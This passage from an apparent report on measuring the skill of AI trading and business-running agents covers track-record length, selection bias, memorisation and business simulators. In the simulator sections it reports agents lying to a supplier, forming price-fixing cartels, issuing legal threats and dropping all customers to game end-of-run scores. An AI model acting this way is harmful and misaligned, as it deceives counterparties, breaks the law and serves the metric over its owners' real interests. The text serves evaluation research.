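A formula removes only the influences it includes, and only as accurately as the evaluator has estimated them. Any influence left out adds to *d* every month. A near-identical company experiences nearly the same influences, including those nobody has identified, so subtracting its result removes them all at once.

The drawback is more noise, because the comparison company has random fluctuations of its own. If the two companies are equally noisy and the correlation between them is ρ, the noise in the difference is *s* × √(2 × (1 − ρ)). If each of the 500 companies in the opening example has a twin with the same 12% noise and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error after three years rises from 3.2 to 3.8 percentage points. But the comparison also removes an error of 7.2 points.

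Comparing each business with a single company is less attractive when there are only a few pairs. Ang and Zhang found that one-year buy-and-hold abnormal returns varied about a third more when measured against a single company than against a portfolio. An evaluator with five businesses might reasonably use a portfolio and accept some benchmark error to avoid the extra noise.

The best source of near-identical cases for an AI agent is usually the owner's own business. A chain with 40 branches could choose 20 at random for the agent and leave the rest with their managers. If more firms want an agent than its developer can serve, a lottery for places would create a similar comparison. Random choice matters more than how closely any two branches match, because even well-matched branches diverge over several years, for example when one gets a new competitor and the other a new railway station.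 Across many randomly chosen branches, such differences tend to balance out, so they add noise without favouring either group.

The two groups also have to stay separate. If the agent cuts prices and draws customers from a comparison branch across town, that branch's loss makes the agent look better, though the chain may have gained nothing overall. Managers in the comparison group may also copy the agent's prices, which hides its effect. Both problems become more likely the longer the evaluation runs.

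A portfolio agent is easier to compare with a benchmark if its trades are too small to move prices, because the evaluator can look up exactly what the owner would have earned in an index fund. The evaluator can then tell without benchmark error whether the owner ended up with more money than the fund would have paid. But the error returns when the evaluator asks whether the extra money came from skill. An agent with a β of 1.3 should beat the index by about 1.8% a year on average just by taking more risk, or about 9% over five years. To subtract the right amount, the evaluator has to know the agent's β throughout the five years, including any changes the agent made to it.

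## How long a record separates an agent's skill from luck?

Suppose an evaluator knows exactly what an index fund of the same risk would have earned, and an agent's portfolio beat that fund by 3% last year. The agent may have chosen its shares well or may have been lucky, and one year of results rarely shows which. How long a record the evaluator needs depends on how large the agent's average lead is compared with how much that lead varies from year to year.

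### The square root of time

Investors use the Sharpe ratio to make this comparison:

ratio = average yearly excess return / standard deviation of yearly excess returns

"Excess" usually means the amount above the return on a safe investment, but an evaluator interested in skill can subtract the benchmark's return instead. An agent that beats its benchmark by 3% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 6%, has a ratio of 0.5.

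The standard error of the average lead shrinks with the square root of the number of years. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, use this to convert the ratio into a *t*-value:

*t* = ratio × √years

| Yearly ratio | Record needed for a *t*-value of 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 years |
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 4 | 3 months |

Many tests of trading agents last about 60 trading days, or 0.24 of a year. An agent needs a Sharpe ratio of about 4 to reach a *t*-value of 2 in that time. For comparison, *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) lists the ratios of about 30 hedge-fund indexes between 2000 and 2011. The best was 2.3, and most were below 1.5.

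An agent whose true ratio is 0.5 has only about a 50% chance of reaching a *t*-value of 2 after 16 years, because luck lowers the measured ratio as often as it raises it. For an 80% chance, the agent would need about 31 years. Over a record as short as 60 days, an agent with no skill has about a one-in-six chance of showing a ratio above 2.

López de Prado gives a lower figure of 10.8 years for a ratio of 0.5 because the calculation uses a *t*-value threshold of 1.645, which an agent without skill reaches 5% of the time. Measuring returns more often hardly shortens the record needed. Using monthly returns instead of daily ones raises the requirement only from 10.8 years to 11.0, since the average return depends mostly on the portfolio's starting and ending values.

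These figures assume that gains and losses follow a bell curve and that one month's result doesn't affect the next. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, derived a minimum track record length that drops the bell-curve assumption:

minimum number of observations = 1 + [1 − skewness × *r* + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × *r*²] × [*z* / (*r* − *r*\*)]²

Here *r* is the ratio per observation, such as per month, *r*\* is the ratio the agent has to beat, and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Skewness is negative when extreme results are mostly losses. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme results are more common.

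López de Prado gives the example of a fund with a yearly ratio of 1.59 over two years. If its returns followed a bell curve, an investor could be 98% confident that its true ratio was above zero. But the fund had occasional large losses, which lowered the confidence to 91%. A third year of similar results would raise it to 95%.

The correction works only if the record already includes the large losses. An agent that sells insurance against market crashes collects a small premium almost every month and loses heavily when a crash comes. If the record ends before a crash, it shows neither the losses that the evaluator most needs to see nor the negative skewness they would produce, so the formula gives too short a required length.

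### Many decisions instead of many years

An agent can also prove itself by making many decisions in a short time. If the results are independent, the same rule applies to each decision:

*t* = (average gain per decision / standard deviation per decision) × √(number of decisions)

Suppose an agent gains 0.5% per trade on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. It needs 400 independent trades to reach a *t*-value of 2. At one trade a week this takes almost eight years, but at 20 a week it takes 20 weeks.

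The same is true of an agent that runs many businesses. If its lead over the benchmark has a yearly ratio of 0.5 in each shop, one shop takes 16 years to give a *t*-value of 2, while 100 independent shops take two months. But shops run by the same agent aren't independent, as noted earlier. If the correlation between any two shops' results is ρ, adding more shops can never reduce the time below

shortest record in years = ρ × (2 / ratio)²

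With a ratio of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.02, it takes a record of about four months to separate skill from luck. If the correlation is 0.3, it takes nearly five years, even with a million shops.

Nor do more shops shorten the payoff delay, so the evaluator still has to wait for the results to arrive.

Overlapping windows can make an evaluator count the same evidence several times. Suppose an agent picks shares every month for five years, and the evaluator measures each pick over the following 12 months. This gives about 50 results, but neighbouring windows share 11 of their 12 months, so one good March appears in up to 12 results. Treating the results as independent inflates the *t*-value by a factor of about √12, or 3.5, so a calculated *t*-value of 3.5 should be about 1. The calendar-time portfolios described earlier avoid this by counting each month once.

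### Picking the best of many agents

So far the evaluator has tested one agent. A buyer usually sees the winner of a contest, and a developer usually publishes the best of many versions. If each unskilled agent has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of *N* passes is

1 − 0.95^*N*

For ten independent agents, this is 40%. Harvey and Liu also give an example with a longer record, a strategy with a yearly ratio of 0.75 over 20 years. That record would be extremely convincing if no other strategies had been tested, since a strategy with no skill would do that well less than once in a thousand tries. But if the strategy is the best of 200 independent ones, the evidence is only as strong as a ratio of 0.32 would be for a strategy tested alone.

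Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for this. Instead of asking whether the winner's ratio is above zero, the evaluator asks whether it is above the ratio that luck alone would give the best of *N* unskilled agents:

bar = √*V* × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))]

*V* is the variance of the agents' measured ratios, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For agents without skill, the variance of a yearly ratio is roughly 1 divided by the number of years, which gives these bars:

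| Length of record | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 trading days | 3.2 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 years | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If 100 unskilled agents enter a 60-day contest, the winner will typically have a Sharpe ratio of about 5. Exceeding that figure isn't enough to show skill, because the best of 100 unskilled agents does so about half the time. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the confidence that the winner's true ratio is above that figure, corrected for skewness and kurtosis as before.

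*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded 545 trials before evaluating its planned trading strategies over 139 days. For one strategy, the bar was 0.26 a day, or about 4 a year, and no strategy came close. Counting every trial may be too strict, since most weren't trading strategies. But the bar rises slowly with the number of trials, and counting only 50 would still put it at about 3 a year, so a rough count is much better than none.

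Counting attempts is harder when the versions resemble one another, because ten slightly different prompts aren't ten independent attempts. The count also depends on how the developer chooses a version. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, describe a developer who tries four prompts with three memory settings and runs each combination five times. Picking the combination with the best average means choosing among 12 candidates, while picking the best single run means choosing among up to 60. The system in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) records every strategy an agent tries by sending them all through one program, so the count doesn't rely on the developer's memory.

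Strict corrections also reject skilled agents. Harvey and Liu compare three methods on six strategies, five of which would pass if tested alone. Only one passes under the Bonferroni method, which multiplies each strategy's p-value by the number of tests. Two pass under Holm's method, which is less strict. Four pass under the third method, which limits the expected share of flukes among the strategies that pass. The strictest method makes sense if one bad agent could ruin the owner, but someone choosing several agents for a small trial can accept a few mistakes.

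The proportion of skilled agents also matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents have a true ratio of 0.5 and the rest have no skill. After 16 years, about 25 of the skilled agents have a *t*-value above 2, but so do about 22 of the others. A buyer who picks at random from these 47 agents has about a 53% chance of getting a skilled one.

The simplest remedy is to pick the winner and then start a new record. The winner's earlier luck doesn't carry over, so the evaluator can treat the new record as a test of a single agent. This takes longer, and a developer who discards the winner whenever the second test goes badly is again selecting among agents by their results.

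### Longer tests of language-model traders

Most early studies of language-model traders used records far too short to show skill. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists several. The agent FinMem was tested on five shares for six months, FinAgent on six shares for six months, and TradingAgents on three shares for three months.

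Li and colleagues first repeated the FinMem test on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft between October 2022 and April 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.68. Over six months, that ratio gives a *t*-value of only about 1.9, even without correcting for Tesla being the best of several results. When Li and colleagues ran the agent, it gained 20% with one language model and 5% with another. Tesla's shares lost 20% in the same months, so an agent could beat them by holding cash. A standard forecasting formula without a language model gained 15%.

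They then built FINSABER, a set of tests that covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the stock market. They used fixed rules to pick companies from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as it stood at the time, rather than using a few famous shares. The agents traded each share separately. For shares picked at random, buying and holding had an average ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Both gaps were statistically significant.

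FinAgent's estimated abnormal return, the part its market risk didn't explain, was 6.6% on shares that had recently been rising. That would be excellent if it were real, but an agent without skill would have a 35% chance of a result at least this extreme (*p* = 0.35). Neither agent showed a statistically significant abnormal return in any setting where the researchers measured it.

The longer period also covered different kinds of market. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, buying and holding had an average ratio of 0.61, while FinAgent's was 0.12. In years when it fell by at least 20%, buying and holding averaged −0.28 and FinAgent −0.38. FinAgent was too cautious in good years and lost more relative to its risk in bad ones. A six-month window would usually have shown only one of these weaknesses.

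These results show that the original tests couldn't support the claims based on them. The results cover only two agent designs running on models from 2024, so we can't infer from them what the models of late 2026 can do.

Longer tests have not become standard, at least among the 18 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed in November 2026. Of the ten that used real market prices and gave full dates for all their tests, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. The reviewers found no study that had corrected its results for the number of versions tried. FinMem's developers chose its risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test itself.

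Some studies repeated their tests several times, but Xu and colleagues point out that this measures only how much the agent's own behaviour varies. Five runs through the same six months still cover one market history. Trading costs also lengthen the record needed. In a one-year reproduction of TradingAgents that the reviewers cite, costs cut the ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. That raises the time needed for a *t*-value of 2 from about 22 years to 83.

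The reviewers chose the 18 studies to cover different designs, so the figures may not represent the whole field. They also judged only what each paper reported, so they would have missed any correction a developer made but didn't mention.

### A test with a thousand decisions

An evaluator with little calendar time can look for moments when an agent has many separate decisions to make. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) did this with 56 large American companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Agents built on five models decided whether to buy or bet against shares before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 share-price drops of at least 3% that followed bad news.

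For the announcements, an agent decided two trading days before the market reacted, traded the next morning and closed its position at the end of the reaction day. Wang compared it with a rule that bought before every announcement. After trading costs, the rule beat the S&P 500 by an average of 0.18% per announcement, with a *t*-value of 0.86. Its results varied widely between years, with a gain of 0.71% in 2020 and a loss of 0.33% in 2026.

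The agents mostly bought too, so their results rose and fell with the rule's. No agent significantly beat the rule, and none beat a simple statistical formula that used the same numbers but no text. The agents' guesses about whether the share would beat the index were right between 47% and 55% of the time.

Buying every share that fell after bad news and holding it for 20 trading days beat the average of the 56 companies by 0.94%, with a *t*-value of 2.02. An agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash bought 96% of these shares and earned about the same. No agent's selection did significantly better than buying them all.

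This simple rule's gain grew with the holding period, from 0.09% after one day to 0.25% after five, so a one-day window would have missed nearly all of the 20-day gain. But the 20-day windows overlapped, and many purchases happened during the same market falls. When Wang combined the purchases into a calendar-time portfolio and adjusted for risk, the *t*-value fell to 0.85, which is too low to be good evidence of a gain.

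The choice of comparison shares mattered even more. Wang sorted news into 11 types, each good or bad, and measured returns over four holding periods, which made 88 combinations. Fourteen combinations had *t*-values of at least 2 in either direction when returns were compared with a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but only four did when returns were compared with the average of the same 56 companies, about as many as chance would produce. The 56 companies had beaten the index during these years, so the comparison with the fund made their general outperformance look like an effect of the news.

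Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Policy-Value Audit*, propose a way to separate an agent's choices from its habits. They compared an agent's decisions with those of a fixed rule on 723 earnings announcements by 44 companies. The agent gained an average of 0.15% more per announcement than the rule. But the rule stayed out of the market in 547 cases, and the agent bought in 294 of them. The average abnormal return across those 547 cases was 0.67%, so an agent that bought in 294 of them at random would also have gained on average.

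To measure this, the researchers randomly reassigned the agent's changes to the rule's decisions among the announcements, keeping the number of each kind of change the same. These shuffled versions gained 0.26% on average. The agent's choices did 0.11 percentage points worse than random ones, although this difference was also too small to distinguish from luck. More data wouldn't have fixed the original comparison, because zero was the wrong benchmark for judging selection.

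A drawback of shuffling is that it treats the agent's decision to buy more often as a habit, even if the agent had good reasons to expect shares to rise. An owner who only wants to know whether the agent made more money than the rule should use the original 0.15%, less trading costs.

### Live contests

Several groups have also run agents on live prices. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two such projects. In DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 accounts traded 12 cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days. The other project ran from June to August 2026, and most of its accounts used pretend money. Neither project's agents showed any skill at predicting which way prices would move, and the second project's agents lost money and did worse than ordinary traders.

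*LiveMACE* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, over about 30 days of simulated trading at live prices. The review by Xu and colleagues also describes Agent Market Arena, which compared agents on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025.

| Contest | Approximate length | Yearly ratio needed for a *t*-value of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DX Terminal Pro | 21 days | 8.3 |
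| *LiveMACE* | 30 days | 7.0 |
| Agent Market Arena | 2 months | 4.9 |
| Second project, June to August 2026 | 3 months | 4.0 |

These figures are for a single account and do not adjust for picking a winner. The 3,505 accounts in DX Terminal Pro do not make up for the short window, because every agent used the same model and chose from the same 12 coins. If the correlation between accounts were 0.3, they would still need a ratio of about 4.6. The researchers were right to group their results by day, which leaves 21 days of evidence instead of 3,505 accounts.

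Rankings are just as uncertain. *LiveOption* (2026) tested agents that trade options and found that typical returns were negative in every task. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only significant difference between agents was the widest gap in trading around earnings announcements. Most of the agents' positions in a ranking could therefore have been due to luck.

A short contest can still show that an agent makes forbidden trades or loses much of its money on reckless bets, but it can't show that a careful agent with a modest lead has skill.

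### Why the window can't grow backwards

An evaluator who finds a 60-day record too short would normally run the strategy on old data, since twenty years of past prices are available immediately. A fixed formula such as "buy whatever rose last month" contains no information about those prices, but a language model's training data may include what happened in those years. The model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, therefore limits how far back a clean test can go.

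Wang measured this directly by giving GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's stock symbol and the dates of an announcement, with no news or prices. The model correctly guessed the direction of the reaction for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. Across all 598 announcements, its guesses were more accurate than those of any agent that had read the news.

Memory also affected trading. Before its cutoff, one agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash gained an average of 0.33% per announcement when it saw the company's name, but only 0.01% when Wang hid the names and dates. After the cutoff, it lost an average of 0.26% when it saw the name.

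A fall in performance after the cutoff doesn't prove that the earlier gains came from memory, because the market also changed. Even the rule of buying before every announcement did worse in 2026. Comparing named and hidden companies gives stronger evidence, because both versions traded in the same market. Seeing the name added 0.30 percentage points before the cutoff and subtracted 0.22 after it, although the second figure could be due to chance. For the other three models with enough data, names made little difference to earnings trades. One of those models was GPT-5.6 Luna, so a trading agent may make little use of the outcomes its model remembers.

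Hiding names solves only part of the problem, because a model may recognise March 2020 from the pattern of prices alone. It also removes knowledge an agent could legitimately use, such as whether a company has survived similar scandals. In Wang's test of share-price falls after bad news, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 chose better shares when it was given names, even for events after its training cutoff. A test without names could therefore underestimate an agent that will have them when it trades for its owner.

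Another option is to train a model only on text written before the test period. Xu and colleagues consider this a reasonable control if the text is reliably dated, but the result applies to the specially trained model, which may be much weaker than the commercial one.

Old data is more useful for finding failures than for proving skill. Li and colleagues couldn't rule out that their agents remembered parts of 2004 to 2024. They argued that any such memory should have helped the agents, which makes the agents' poor results more convincing. If the agents had beaten the market, the same test would have shown very little about their skill, because memory could have explained the result.

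The evaluator is left with the period between the training cutoff and today, and can lengthen it only by waiting. In Wang's study, all the models' cutoffs came before July 2026, and the clean test contained 75 announcements and 53 price falls. For a result to be significant, an agent has to guess the direction correctly more than 54.2% of the time with 598 announcements, and more than 62.7% of the time with 75. One of the 34 agent versions reached a *t*-value of 2 on the clean announcements, which is about what luck would produce, but the test was too small to rule out modest skill.

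Each new model needs a new record. If a developer releases a model six months after its cutoff and replaces it a year later, the model's clean record is at most 18 months long by then. That is enough to detect a ratio of about 1.6, but detecting a ratio of 0.5 would take more than ten times as long. Combining the old and new models' records gives a longer history of the developer's products, but not of a single agent.

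Testing more companies at once can partly make up for a short record. Wang's clean period lasted about four months. At the same pace, the same 56 companies would take more than two and a half years to produce 598 clean announcements, while about 450 companies could produce them in four months. The extra companies would reduce the noise from individual announcements, but all the results would still come from the same four months of one market.

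## Can a simulated year replace a real one?

In a simulated business, a year passes as fast as the agent can make its decisions. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a small technology company for a simulated year. Each run with Claude Opus 4.6 took about 70 minutes and cost $86 in model fees. At that rate, an evaluator could collect a hundred years of results in five days for under $9,000.

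Simulation also avoids two problems with real records. A model can't have memorised an invented company's results during training, because the company has no history. The evaluator can also restart the company with the same random events and change one decision to see its effect, which is impossible with a real shop.

In return, the evaluator has to trust the simulator's designers, who decide how much each decision earns and how long the payoff takes.

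### What the simulators delay

In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, choosing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. According to the research group Epoch AI, some suppliers are hostile, deliveries can arrive late or not at all, and customers can demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

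Although the evaluation window in this test is a year, most decisions still pay off quickly, seemingly within days or weeks. He et al. point out that an agent that sets a bad price in Vending-Bench sees its sales drop the next day. The long run mainly tests whether an agent stays consistent. In the original version, agents fell into repetitive loops, made up facts and issued legal threats. An agent could avoid these failures and still be bad at long-term investment.

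YC-Bench has slower consequences. The company starts with $200,000 and eight employees, and earns money by completing contracts for six clients. Completing a contract builds trust with that client, which can eventually halve the work on later contracts, but it slightly reduces trust with the other clients and permanently raises the pay of everyone who worked on it. With about a third of the clients, the work at least triples once the agent accepts a contract, and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its own record of failures.

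The 500-day CEO-BENCH has other delays besides the research projects and billing cycles described earlier. A company's reputation spreads from one group of customers to another, and rivals gradually copy its improvements. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has agents manage a football club for 20 simulated years, in which young players and new facilities take years to pay off.

| Test | Simulated time | What counts at the end | Runs per model |
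|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | 1 year | Money | 5 |
| YC-Bench | 1 year | Money | 3 |
| CEO-BENCH | 500 days | Money | 3 |
| FM-Bench | 20 years | Honours won, growth in the club's net worth, value of the players | 3 |

Chen and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average on Vending-Bench 2. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. But that agent was competing with two others, so its result may not be comparable with those of agents that had no competitors.

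Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on Collinear AI's *YC-Bench* leaderboard, with an average of $1.27 million, and the Chinese model GLM-5 ranks second, with $1.21 million. Those results date from April 2026, and both models now have successors. In its best CEO-BENCH run, Claude Fable 5 turned $1 million into $12.6 million.

### Stopping the clock early

A simulator records the company's money throughout the run, so an evaluator can check what a shorter window would have shown.

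In YC-Bench, the models' average funds start to separate in February or March, about 60 days into the year. By then the best models have settled on one or two clients, whose growing trust lets them finish more contracts each month. Models that spread their work across many clients never get much reduction in workload, while their payroll keeps rising. A 30-day test would have shown little difference between the two groups. A test of four or five months might have had the same leaders as the full year, because early differences tend to grow.

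The same shortcut doesn't work on CEO-BENCH. In Fable 5's best run, the agent went from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 as it paid for product development, advertising and computing capacity. An evaluator who stopped there would have recorded a 37% loss on a run that later made more than $11 million. In one GPT-5.5 run from the July 2026 results, the agent held $6.58 million partway through but finished with $33,000. Stopping near the peak would have made it look like an excellent manager.

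Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of models in FM-Bench also settles only late in the 20 years. The sixty-day figure is therefore specific to YC-Bench, where the most important choice comes early and its effects build up steadily. An evaluator can't apply it to another simulator, let alone a real company, without knowing how long decisions take to pay off there.

### Companies with cash but no customers

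Two of the best models in CEO-BENCH, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ran their customer numbers down to zero before the final count. This did not lower their scores. The benchmark scores a company with $5 million and no customers the same as one with $5 million and thousands of subscribers, though a real buyer would pay far more for the second.

An end-of-window effect could explain the loss of every customer, since money spent on keeping subscribers late in the run brings in renewals after scoring ends. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the closing date was the cause. In the first version of their results, Opus 4.8 lost its customers around the middle of the simulation, after deciding to cut expenses and collect what income it could. With months still to go, profitable customers would have been worth keeping. The agent may instead have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that keeping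 up with rivals would cost more than its customers paid.

FM-Bench has more direct evidence. It measured how much each of 15 models reduced slow-paying investment as the end approached. Models that invested less late in the simulation tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.58 between late investment and score (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). The relationship appeared in all three simulated worlds.

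This happened even though FM-Bench's scoring discourages a last-minute sell-off. It averages the club's net worth over the last three seasons and counts players and facilities as well as cash. That protects assets the club already has, but a youth player who will become a star in year 23 still adds little to the score, because it doesn't include a full terminal value, an estimate of what the club will go on to earn.

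The correlation doesn't prove that cutting investment raised the scores. The better models also left less cash idle and renewed players' contracts earlier, so they may have scored higher because they were better managers in several ways. Still, cutting slow investment is sensible if the simulation ends after season 20. An owner who plans to keep the club would want the agent to keep investing, so might choose the wrong agent from this ranking.

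### A company with only 50 days

Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version of CEO-BENCH, in which the agents had to maximise their cash by day 50. Every model they evaluated finished with less than the $1 million it started with. The researchers took this as a sign that today's models are also weak at working toward short-term goals.

Another explanation is that 50 days is too short to recover an investment in this simulator. In its successful 500-day run, Fable 5 had far less cash on day 30 than it started with. The fixed rule that beat every model in the full test would spend about $340,000 on development, advertising and support in the first 50 days, based on its published settings and not counting computing capacity. It starts advertising on day 20, which leaves only a month before day 50 to collect money from the customers those advertisements attract. A strategy that ends the full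 run with almost 16 times its starting cash could easily look like a failure on day 50.

But the agents in the short version had a 50-day goal. An agent that saw no way to earn its money back in time could have spent very little and presumably kept most of the $1 million. The agents that invested anyway must have misjudged how soon the investment would pay off or failed to adjust to the deadline. In the first version of the results, GPT-5.5 made a profit in 50 days, which suggests that doing so was possible under the simulator's rules at the time.

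The researchers' explanation therefore has some support, although the agents' weakness may be in estimating payoff delays more than in short-term management generally. The result also casts doubt on whether the agents in the full test timed their exits carefully, because agents that adapted well to a closing date should have lost less in a test where most investments couldn't pay off.

The agents' spending might settle this question, though their final cash can't. If the same model spends much less on research and development in the short version than in the first 50 days of the full one, it is responding to the closing date. If it spends about the same, it is probably following its usual plan for running a startup.

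### Few runs and one market

A simulated year is easier to repeat than a real one, but most of these tests still have only three runs per model, which is too few to separate the leaders. Opus 4.6's average of $1.27 million in YC-Bench includes one run that ended at $750,000, so the other two averaged about $1.53 million. Even if those two had ended with the same amount, the standard error of the average would be about $260,000, more than four times Opus's lead over GLM-5. The gap between the top three and the rest is more convincing, since each of the three made at least twice as much as the fourth-place model.

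CEO-BENCH uses the same random seed for every run, so its three runs show how much a model's decisions vary but not how the model would perform in a different market. Testing a trading agent five times on the same six months of prices has a similar problem.

Reporting only the best run also hides a lot of risk. In CEO-BENCH's first results, GPT-5.5's best run ended with $21.3 million, while its other two went bankrupt. The owner of a real company can't start over and keep the best outcome, as a developer can with a simulation. Fable 5's early results are harder to interpret. According to Chen and colleagues, one of its three runs stopped because the model refused a request, and in the other two Opus 4.8 sometimes answered in its place.

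The fixed rule's victory also needs some qualification. The rule sets its prices once, concentrates on one group of customers and spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for them. Its designers tried 24 versions on the same seed they used to test the agents, then kept the one that made the most money. They also gave it the simulator's table of which advertising channel works best for each group, while the agents had to work this out from sales data. Without that table, the same rule might not have beaten the agents in a new market.

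It would be fairer to choose the rule on some seeds and test it on others, with the advertising table hidden. If the rule still beat the agents, that would be a poor result for them, because the rule does no market research and never negotiates with a customer.

The software that connects the model to the simulated company can also change the result. In CEO-BENCH, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when they worked through the coding tools Claude Code and Codex instead of the researchers' simpler program. In YC-Bench, GPT-5.4 Mini's average funds more than doubled when it could see its last 30 turns instead of 20, but fell sharply when it could see more. The published ranking may therefore not hold for a buyer whose agent will use different software from the test.

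### Simulator error

More runs on more seeds would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't correct the simulator's rules. The difference between what a decision earns in the simulator and what it would earn in a real business is simulator error:

real effect = simulated effect + simulator error

Simulation error, like benchmark error, doesn't average out. It is also likely to matter more for slow decisions, because their payoffs depend on more of the designers' assumptions.

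In CEO-BENCH, for example, each time rivals copy the company's general improvements, they can match between 20% and 50% of its lead. If they match 35% each time, an improvement keeps about 27% of its lead after three rounds of copying. If they match only 10%, one of the weaker settings the researchers tried, it keeps 73%. A research project that loses money in the first case might be very profitable in the second. Chen and colleagues found that weakening the rivals made the test significantly easier, and removing them made it easier still by a wide margin.

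In YC-Bench, the winning strategy is to depend on one or two clients, because trust makes this very profitable. He and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator has no random external shocks, so a trusted client can't suddenly go bankrupt. A real company that depended on one client could do well for years before such a shock ruined it. In YC-Bench, an agent that kept several clients as insurance would give up profit every month and never benefit.

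Some simulators also don't penalize agents for bad conduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Fable 5 lying to a supplier about having a lower offer from a competitor. In other Andon Labs business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. In real markets, a cartel can lead to prosecution years later, and suppliers may stop dealing with a customer who lies to them. Unless the designers simulate these consequences, an agent's score will include the profit from a cartel but not the penalty.

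Language models can introduce their own errors when they play the other characters. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench for using a model as the supplier, because this can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. Their benchmark, CEO-BENCH, uses formulas for almost everything. This makes its customers harder to fool, but it reduces product quality to a number and leaves out legal compliance, fundraising and security, so an agent that spends nothing on security can't suffer a data breach.

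Even a small change to a simulation's rules might change how well a model appears to perform. In CEO-BENCH's first results, the best runs of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made $27.8 million and $21.3 million, both more than the fixed rule's $15.8 million. In the July results, the fixed rule scored the same but beat every model, and GPT-5.5 no longer finished above its starting cash in any run.

The two versions describe at least one part of the simulator differently. In the first, a plan that doesn't allow a customer enough usage subtracts a penalty from their opinion of the product. In the later one, the shortage scales down their whole opinion. This difference could have ruined a strategy of selling cheap plans with low limits, while leaving the rule's more generous plans unaffected. Luck is another possible explanation, given how much GPT-5.5's first three runs varied.

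An evaluator can look for simulator error by changing the simulator's assumptions. YC-Bench lets users adjust its settings, so they could cut the benefit of trust from 50% to 10%, or add a small chance each month that a client fails. If the same agent wins under most plausible settings, its lead probably doesn't depend on one designer's guess. If the ranking changes, the evaluator at least knows which fact about the real business to find out before choosing an agent.

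### A month in a real shop

Real deployments have the opposite weakness. Their consequences are genuine, but the window is usually short. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Employees talked it into giving discounts. When one of them pointed out that almost all its customers were employees, the agent announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. An evaluator who stopped watching after the announcement would have wrongly concluded that the agent had corrected its mistake.

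A later experiment in a newspaper's office went worse. One agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. According to Futurism, the business started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Futurism contrasted this failure with the much better simulated results of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The improvement may be real, but we can't tell from the comparison how much of it would carry over to an office, because both the model and the business had changed. To find out, someone would have to run several agents in the simulator, give each a similar real shop and check whether they rank the same in both. A few months of this would be more useful than another hundred simulated years, at least for decisions that pay off within those months.

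Designers already use real shops to improve their simulators. Vending-Bench 2 builds on lessons from real deployments, and its hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands make it messier than the original. But a month-long deployment in an office is too short to show whether customers leave a year after the service gets worse, or whether a supplier remembers a lie when the contract comes up for renewal. Designers have therefore had the least chance to check the slowest consequences in their simulators.

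Records from existing companies can fill part of that gap. If a few hundred shops have cut customer support, a designer can look up how many customers left and when, then build that delay into the simulator. The figures would need careful interpretation, since shops that cut support may already have been in trouble. No such records exist yet for decisions that few companies have made, such as letting an AI agent set every price for five years.

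## Can early measurements predict the late outcome?

An evaluator can use records from existing companies to improve a simulator, or to predict late outcomes from early measurements without building one. For example, if shops whose customers reordered within three months were usually profitable two years later, the evaluator could check for reorders at an agent's shop after three months and predict whether it will be profitable two years later.

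For decades, medical researchers have used early measurements, called surrogates, in place of late outcomes. A trial of a cancer drug may measure whether tumours shrink, because waiting to see how long patients live could take years.

### Prentice's condition

A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the late outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Among patients with the same surrogate measurement, the treatment should make no further difference to the outcome:

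P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

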